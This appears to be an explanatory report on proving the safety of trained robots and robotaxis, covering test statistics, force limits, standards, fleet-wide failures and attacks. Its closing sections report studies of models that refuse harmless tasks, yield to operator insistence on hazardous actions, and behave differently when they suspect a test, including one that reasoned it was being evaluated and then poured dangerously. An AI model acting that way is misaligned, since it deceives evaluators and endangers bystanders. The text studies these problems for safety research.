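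*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) gives worst-case limits on the performance of policies that learn by imitating human demonstrations. It calculates them from a small number of real attempts, without assumptions about the robot's hardware, its training data or the physics of the room. However, the attempts must resemble the conditions of use. Badithela and colleagues make this condition explicit by defining a robot's performance as an average over a stated distribution of real environments, from which testers draw at random. Nobody can specify that distribution for a robot that strangers will use in their homes.

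*Physical AI* also warns that robot trials may not be independent, because they often share a setup or an operator. Fifty attempts in one kitchen mostly show how the robot performs in that kitchen. If a robot succeeds once in each of 50 homes chosen at random, it could still fail in 5.8 percent of homes, so the number of homes matters more than the number of attempts in each. Abuelsamen applies this reasoning to unfamiliar objects and calculates that estimating the success rate on them to within 10 percentage points takes about 93 different objects.

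### Making failures harmless

A robot needs less testing if it is so weak, slow and light that its mistakes rarely hurt anyone. Factories already use this approach for collaborative robots, which work near people without a fence. Prather and Keller explain that these robots must avoid contact with people and limit the force of any contact that does happen, so that it is unlikely to cause injury.

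When a robot's force is limited, evaluators can count unintended contacts as a surrogate for serious injuries. Suppose injury research shows that a robot's arm, at its limited force and speed, seriously injures someone in at most one contact in 10,000. A limit of one serious injury per million hours then allows one unintended contact per 100 hours. An evaluator can support the claim that the robot meets this limit, at 95 percent confidence, with 300 hours of work without an unintended contact, instead of 3 million hours without a serious injury. The physical limit holds whatever the trained policy does, as long as the policy cannot override it, so the injury research still applies after software updates.

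Limiting a robot's force works best for a fixed or wheeled robot that handles soft, cold, blunt objects. A gentle arm can still spill boiling water, hand a child a bottle of pills or leave a pan on a lit stove, and the resulting harm doesn't depend on how hard the robot pushes. Prather and Keller also note that future humanoids may help elderly people out of bed, which takes more force than the standard for collaborative robots allows. A limit that is safe for adult workers may be too high for children. Lim reports that the G1's kick delivers about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram (22-pound) object, and that experts consider this enough to damage a small child's internal organs.

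Force limits on the arms also do not limit the energy of a fall. The average humanoid in the IEEE study group's 2025 report is 163 centimeters (5 feet 4 inches) tall and weighs 66 kilograms (145 pounds). If its center of mass is about 80 centimeters above the floor, a fall releases roughly 500 joules, about as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from 10 meters. An arm with 5 kilograms of moving mass carries about 0.6 joules at half a meter per second.

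### Restricting the tasks

A manufacturer can also limit what the robot does, much as an operational design domain limits where a car drives. If a robot may do only ten kinds of work, each with its own claim of at most one serious injury per million hours, the total testing needed falls from 3 billion hours to 30 million. That would still take 1,000 robots ten years, so even a restricted robot needs other evidence or a less demanding claim for the safest tasks.

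Restricting a robot to a list of permitted tasks protects people only if something enforces the restriction. In a car factory, the employer can keep the robot at one station. In a home, a robot that accepts instructions in ordinary words has to recognize when a request is not on the list, and a trained network would probably make that judgment. Testing therefore also has to cover whether the robot refuses the right requests. Even a permitted instruction such as "clear the table" could lead to a prohibited action if there is a lit candle among the plates.

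Restricting a robot's tasks doesn't control the people near it either. Both G1 robots that hurt children were doing what they had been brought in to do. The more tasks a manufacturer removes, the closer the robot comes to a special-purpose machine, and the less reason there is to buy a general-purpose one.

### Separate protective systems

The third way is to add a safety monitor, such as a laser scanner that cuts power to the arm when someone comes too close. Engineers can test the monitor by itself, as often as they like. Suppose the trained policy makes a dangerous movement near a person once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to stop the arm once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the two fail independently, there is one unprotected dangerous movement per million hours. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the policy and the monitor both fail no more often than this takes about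 3,700 hours without a dangerous movement and 3,700 staged emergencies without a missed stop. A test rig could stage that many emergencies in a few days.

Almost all of this saving depends on the policy and the stop failing independently, which Butler and Finelli found impractical to demonstrate for aircraft software. A dark room or a glass door might interfere with the policy's cameras and the scanner at once. The staged emergencies also have to resemble the ones the policy will cause. If the policy usually endangers people by reaching around an obstacle, and the testers staged only direct approaches, they have not measured how reliably the stop works in the emergencies it will usually face.

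Some harms would not trigger the stop. A distance sensor cannot detect that the robot has put bleach in a drinking glass. A robot that helps someone get dressed has to touch them, so it needs a rule that permits the right kind of contact, and that is much harder to check than a rule that forbids contact.

Stopping can itself be dangerous for a robot that has to balance. When a factory robot at Tesla's plant in Austin had its metal claws in an engineer's back and arm, another worker pressed the emergency stop, according to Infobae. Cutting the power is usually safest for a machine bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot without power falls over. Its designers need a controlled way for it to kneel or sit, and that complicated movement needs its own testing, perhaps on stairs or with a load in the robot's hands.

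### What the standards cover

Safety standards for robots generally assume that the manufacturer knows where the robot will work. BSI, the British standards body, explained that balancing robots needed a new standard because the existing ones each leave out something important. According to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, ISO 13482 covers robots used outside industry, including personal care robots, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 has absorbed the force and pressure limits for collaborative robots.

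| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from moving around; places open to the public |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that must actively balance |
| ISO 13482 | Robots outside industry, including personal care | Industrial workplaces |
| ISO 25785-1 (in preparation) | Industrial robots that must actively balance | Homes and public places |

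ANSI, the American standards body, states in its catalogue that ISO 10218-1 does not apply where the public has access, and gives consumer products as an example. A humanoid that moves from a factory to a shopping center therefore comes under a different standard, although its body and software are the same. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* adds that falling and recovering balance fit neither the rules for robot cells nor those for driverless trucks.

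Work on the new standard began in July 2025 and is scheduled to take three years, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a supplier in the working group. The standard was at the committee draft stage in 2026. ISO, the international standards body, says it covers robots that could become unstable without power, used in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A separate part will cover installing them for particular applications. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls remotely, and work with dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal.

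The draft addresses hazards that arise when a robot is "used as intended" or misused in ways the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. A manufacturer can list both kinds of use for a truck that carries pallets, but for a robot sold to do whatever its owner asks, nearly everything is an intended use and the list of foreseeable misuse has no obvious end. ISO's summary of the draft does not mention software trained on data or set a failure rate. A manufacturer could presumably meet requirements for brakes, stability and emergency stops without showing how often a trained policy makes a dangerous choice.

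Researchers haven't filled the gap yet. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most concerned physical safety, that fewer covered cybersecurity, standards or social effects, and that safety standards lag behind the technology. Prather and Keller propose dividing the work among standards bodies, with ASTM developing test methods, IEEE performance measures and ISO safety thresholds.

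China is moving faster. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed creating at least 100 standards for humanoids by 2028, including methods for testing and grading what the robots can do, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In December it proposed nine mandatory standards. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that they include electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. Each is due to take 18 months to draft, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026). Under the ethics standard, a robot would have to identify itself as a robot whenever it is on, and a user would have to confirm any intimate physical contact. Every robot would also carry a unique code that nobody can alter, which would help investigators trace an injury to a particular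 machine. But calculating a failure rate also requires the hours of use, and the published accounts of the plan mention no duty to report them.

In a notice of November 23, 2026, the US agency NIOSH asked eight questions about humanoid robots at work, including which tests or measures would show how safe they are under realistic conditions. NIOSH suggests that experience with fixed industrial robots may not fully answer these questions, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026). The notice proposes no rules, and the public has until February 22, 2027 to reply.

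## Failures shared across a fleet or absent during testing

A manufacturer that needs 3 million hours of robot work could collect them quickly by running many copies of one robot at once. RAND assumes that samples are independent, so 1,000 robots working for one hour count the same as one robot working for 1,000 hours. But the copies run the same software, often rely on the same network and remote staff, and may all meet the same storm on the same day, so their failures may not be independent. Testing can also be easier on the robot than real use, for instance because nobody in the test is trying to make it fail.

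### Robot-hours and calendar days

If 1,000 robots each work continuously for 1,000 hours, they accumulate a million robot-hours in 42 days. If none fails, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per million robot-hours, provided that the robots fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single event such as a faulty update or a network outage makes many machines fail together. Only calendar time counts as exposure to such events, because they affect the whole fleet at once. Forty-two days without one give an upper limit of about one every two weeks. Lowering that limit to one a year takes three years without such an event, regardless of the number of robots.

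The table compares two imaginary fleets of 1,000 robots that work around the clock. In both, each robot fails once in a million hours on average.

| | Robots fail independently | All 1,000 robots fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million robot-hours | 1 | 1 |
| Average time between events in the fleet | 42 days | 114 years |
| Robots that fail in each event | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a 42-day test includes an event | 63% | 0.1% |

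The published failure rate would be the same for both fleets, but a 42-day test would almost certainly miss the fault in the second.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a human assistant to confirm it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had little trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed. Some cars stood waiting at intersections, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

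The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. After over 96 percent of these, the car drove on by itself, and staff retrieved the other cars by hand. The total overstates the effect of the dark lights because it includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion.

A test of one car at one dark light would not have revealed the failure. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. The limit was the number of people answering requests. About 70 staff assist Waymo's entire fleet at any time, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. If each answered one request a minute, for example, 60 requests a minute would cause hardly any delay. At 80 a minute, the backlog would grow by 10 every minute, and after half an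 hour a new request would wait more than four minutes.

CBS News also reports that the mobile network failed and cut cars off from their base, which Waymo's filing does not mention. Either way, all the cars shared the cause. Waymo's cars had already driven more than 100 million miles without a driver by then, but the number of large blackouts a fleet encounters depends on how many years it operates, however many miles it drives.

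A developer can shorten that wait by staging any shared cause it thinks of. Testers can cut the network, darken every simulated traffic light at once or flood the remote staff with requests, and repeat each test as often as they like. Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so its cars send fewer requests. Calendar exposure still limits testing for shared causes that nobody has thought of.

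Failures that happen together can also do more harm than the same number spread over a year. At 5:46 p.m. that day the mayor wrote to Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo says it knows of two cases in which emergency crews moved its cars. Stanford CIS, a law school center that studies technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which are hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent. Koopman, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), wants regulators to demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

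On March 31, 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze at the same time in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure (Caixin Global, 2026). Independent failures could not plausibly produce this. If 1,000 cars each froze independently once in 1,000 hours on average and took two hours to clear, about two would be frozen at any moment. The chance of finding 100 frozen at once would be less than one in 10^100.

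### One defect in every car

Vehicles in a fleet also share faults in their driving software, even when those faults do not appear in every vehicle at once. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo encountered an impassable flooded stretch of road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The company then recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software might let them drive into standing water (NHTSA letter, 2026). It had recalled 3,067 in December 2025 after Texas officials reported at least 19 cases of its cars illegally passing stopped school buses (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says*, 2025).

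A third recall shows how clustered failures widen the uncertainty in a failure rate. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed, and estimates that all of them had the defect. It gives dates for 13 such events: one in Phoenix on April 11, five there on April 19, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, when seven cars drove into closed lanes. If the 13 events were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about half to 1.7 times the observed rate. If each date had one underlying cause, there were only three independent events, and the interval would run from about a fifth to 2.9 times the observed rate.

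Sharing software also makes it faster to correct a fleet than to retrain a few thousand human drivers. Waymo began installing the correction on June 16 and had it in every affected vehicle by June 29. But a faulty update would spread just as fast, unless the developer tries it on a small part of the fleet first.

This correction was not enough. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026, after three of its cars entered the same closed construction zone near Burlingame and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. The department said these incidents came after Waymo had made corrections for similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo also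 suspended freeway service in other states. A week later Waymo paused all service in San Francisco because several cars got stuck on flooded streets in a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco*).

### When the rarest failure does the most harm

A failure rate treats every event of the stated kind as equal. Severity-weighted risk multiplies the rate of each kind of failure by the harm it does and adds up the results:

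expected harm per hour = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + …

Here λ is the rate of one kind of failure and *s* is the number of people it harms. Consider a robot with two faults:

| | Mild fault | Severe fault |
|---|---|---|
| How often it occurs | once in 10 million hours | once in a billion hours |
| People harmed each time | 1 | 1,000 |
| People harmed per billion hours | 100 | 1,000 |
| Hours without a failure needed to support this rate at 95 percent confidence | 30 million | 3 billion |

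The severe fault causes ten times the expected harm, and ruling out a higher rate for it takes a hundred times as much testing. It barely changes the overall failure rate, which is 101 failures per billion hours with the severe fault and 100 without it. Estimating the overall rate to within 20 percent takes 96 failures, or about 950 million hours, and a test that long still has a 39 percent chance of including no severe failure.

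Weighting failures by severity gives the right quantity to estimate, but testing may not estimate it accurately. In 30 million hours, the expected number of mild failures is three, and there is a 97 percent chance of no severe failure. If none occurs, the evaluator would report about 0.1 people harmed per million hours, when the true figure is 1.1.

One robot in a kitchen can hardly harm 1,000 people, though a robot that contaminates a batch of food or medicine might. A fault shared by 1,000 robots, each working beside a person, could harm that many directly. In that case the severe fault in the table would occur in the fleet once in 114 years, and the fleet would take 342 years to accumulate 3 billion robot-hours. Enlarging the fleet to 100,000 robots would not make the event occur sooner, but the event could then harm 100,000 people.

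An evaluator can keep severe failures visible by setting a separate limit for each level of severity, as Waymo does when it reports serious crashes apart from minor ones. But testing still cannot show that a system meets the strictest limits. Limiting *s* is often easier than measuring λ. A laboratory that gives its robot only small amounts of a toxic chemical limits the size of the worst spill, and an inspector can check the amount without waiting for a failure.

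### Failures that someone provokes

Testing measures how often dangerous situations arise by chance, but an attacker tries to create them. Suppose that one scene in a billion makes a robot swing its arm at a bystander. A million randomly chosen test scenes would have a 0.1 percent chance of including it. An attacker who could rule out half of the remaining scenes with each attempt would find it in 30 attempts, because 2^30 is just over a billion. Real searches are less efficient, but they can still be far faster than random testing. Once attackers find such a scene, they can cause the failure as often as they choose, possibly on every robot with the same software.

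*SoK* (2026), a review of security research on robots that run on large general-purpose networks, lists studies from 2025 and 2026 that looked for such weaknesses by attacking vision-language-action models. Some of the attacks work through objects in the robot's surroundings, and one study describes attacks that carry over from one model to another. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, adds that a single disturbance can cascade through a long sequence of actions. These studies show that the weaknesses exist but give no failure rate for real use, which would depend on how many people attack robots and how hard they try.

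Ordinary users can provoke failures too. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six vision-language models, which process images and text, control of a simulated robot arm. Each task paired a harmless instruction with a hazard in the scene, such as putting away a knife when the only free surface was a child's toy box. If the model declined, a scripted operator insisted up to three times without mentioning the hazard. The study also posed the same tasks as chat questions, and 41 percent of all unsafe outcomes in the study came after such insistence.

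Operator insistence can greatly increase a single model's failure rate. When Claude Fable 5.2 controlled the robot step by step, it carried out the dangerous instruction at once in 2 of 220 episodes and after insistence in 54 more. Its failure rate is therefore about 1 percent if operators accept a refusal and 25 percent if they always insist. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never carried out the dangerous instruction in 1,131 episodes with insistence, but when they controlled the robot, they left 20 and 28 percent of the harmless versions of the tasks unfinished, respectively.

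Alt also accounted for dependence between episodes. Object positions were fixed, so ten runs of a task differed only by chance in the model's output, and he treated the eleven tasks as his sample rather than the thousands of episodes. The unsafe rate rose from 14 percent in chat to 47 percent with the simulated arm, a difference of 33 points with an interval from 22 to 43. Treating every episode as independent would have given a margin of about 5 points either way, roughly half the width of the one he reported.

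The closest thing to a test for deliberate attacks is to hire skilled people to attack the robot. If they find nothing in a month, that is evidence that the robot can resist attackers with similar skill, access and time, but it does not give a failure rate. Attackers also adapt to the defenses they meet. Limits on force or speed are more dependable, as long as the attacker cannot change them.

### Machines that respond to signs of a test

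In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to run their emission controls fully only when the software detected an official test. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed this. Trained software could also come to behave differently in tests, without anyone intending it, if tests look different from ordinary use and the software's output depends on the difference.

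Language models can often tell tests from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that if a model recognizes an evaluation and changes its behavior as a result, the test results could fail to show how it behaves in use. Disguising tests better may not fully solve the problem, because some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give these models. The task itself then reveals that it is a test.

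The direction of the error is uncertain. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) treats recognizing a simulation and recognizing a safety test as separate problems. A test may overstate the danger if a model treats its surroundings as simulated and does things it would not do for real, but it may understate the danger if the model identifies the safety test and avoids harmful actions it would otherwise take. In that investigation, every model except GPT-6 Astra described the online services it reached as real more often than as simulated.

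A short calculation shows why extra hours do not help. Let *a* be the share of test hours in which the software responds to signs of a test, *v* its failure rate in those hours and *u* its rate in ordinary use. Then

measured rate = a × v + (1 − a) × u

If a robot causes 10 injuries per million hours in ordinary use but none when it reacts to being tested, which it does in 90 percent of test hours, the measured rate is 1 per million. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.4 after 30 million test hours and from 0.96 to 1.04 after 3 billion. More testing narrows the interval around 1 but does not bring it closer to the true rate of 10.

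For robots, the evidence so far comes only from simulation. In Alt's hazardous episodes with visible written reasoning, the model seemed to suspect a test in 19 percent when it gave a single answer and in 6 percent when it controlled the robot step by step. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Its episodes were unsafe 24 percent of the time when it seemed to suspect a test and 39 percent of the time otherwise. If it suspected a test in a fifth of its episodes, this gap would lower its measured unsafe rate only from 39 to 36 percent.

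The suspicion may not have caused the gap, since an obvious hazard could both look like a test and be easier to avoid. In one episode the model's reasoning identified a simulated evaluation and concluded that it was probably meant to do the dangerous pour, and the model poured. Alt has not yet repeated the experiment on a physical arm. Smaller networks that only turn images into movements may have nothing like a concept of a test, but they could still respond to laboratory lighting or a familiar table.

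One way to address this bias is to make tests harder to distinguish from use. Alt put one or two harmless tasks before each hazard because models that met the hazard immediately had often suspected a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that the rate at which GPT-5.2 identified its situation as a test was much closer to the real-use rate in simulated deployments than in traditional tests. Testers of a robot could stage an unannounced hazard during an ordinary working day.

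Reading a model's reasoning helps less, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add certain notes to its code only in evaluations. Shifting the model's internal activity toward the pattern associated with real use reduced this behavior. Testers might detect a hidden difference between behavior in tests and in real use by applying the same shift during a safety test and checking whether failures become more common. However, earlier work cited in the paper found that the effects of such interventions vary in size and direction.

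Records from robots in service provide a more direct comparison. If the tests predict one unintended contact per 1,000 hours and the first robots in use have ten, the tests misrepresented real use, whatever the reason. This works for frequent events, but for rare injuries it takes as long as any other count. Alt suggests a separate monitor that checks each pour or placement against the laboratory's records, which does not depend on how the model behaves in tests. A monitor that follows fixed rules would block the mixing of bleach with acid whether or not the model had treated the situation as a test.
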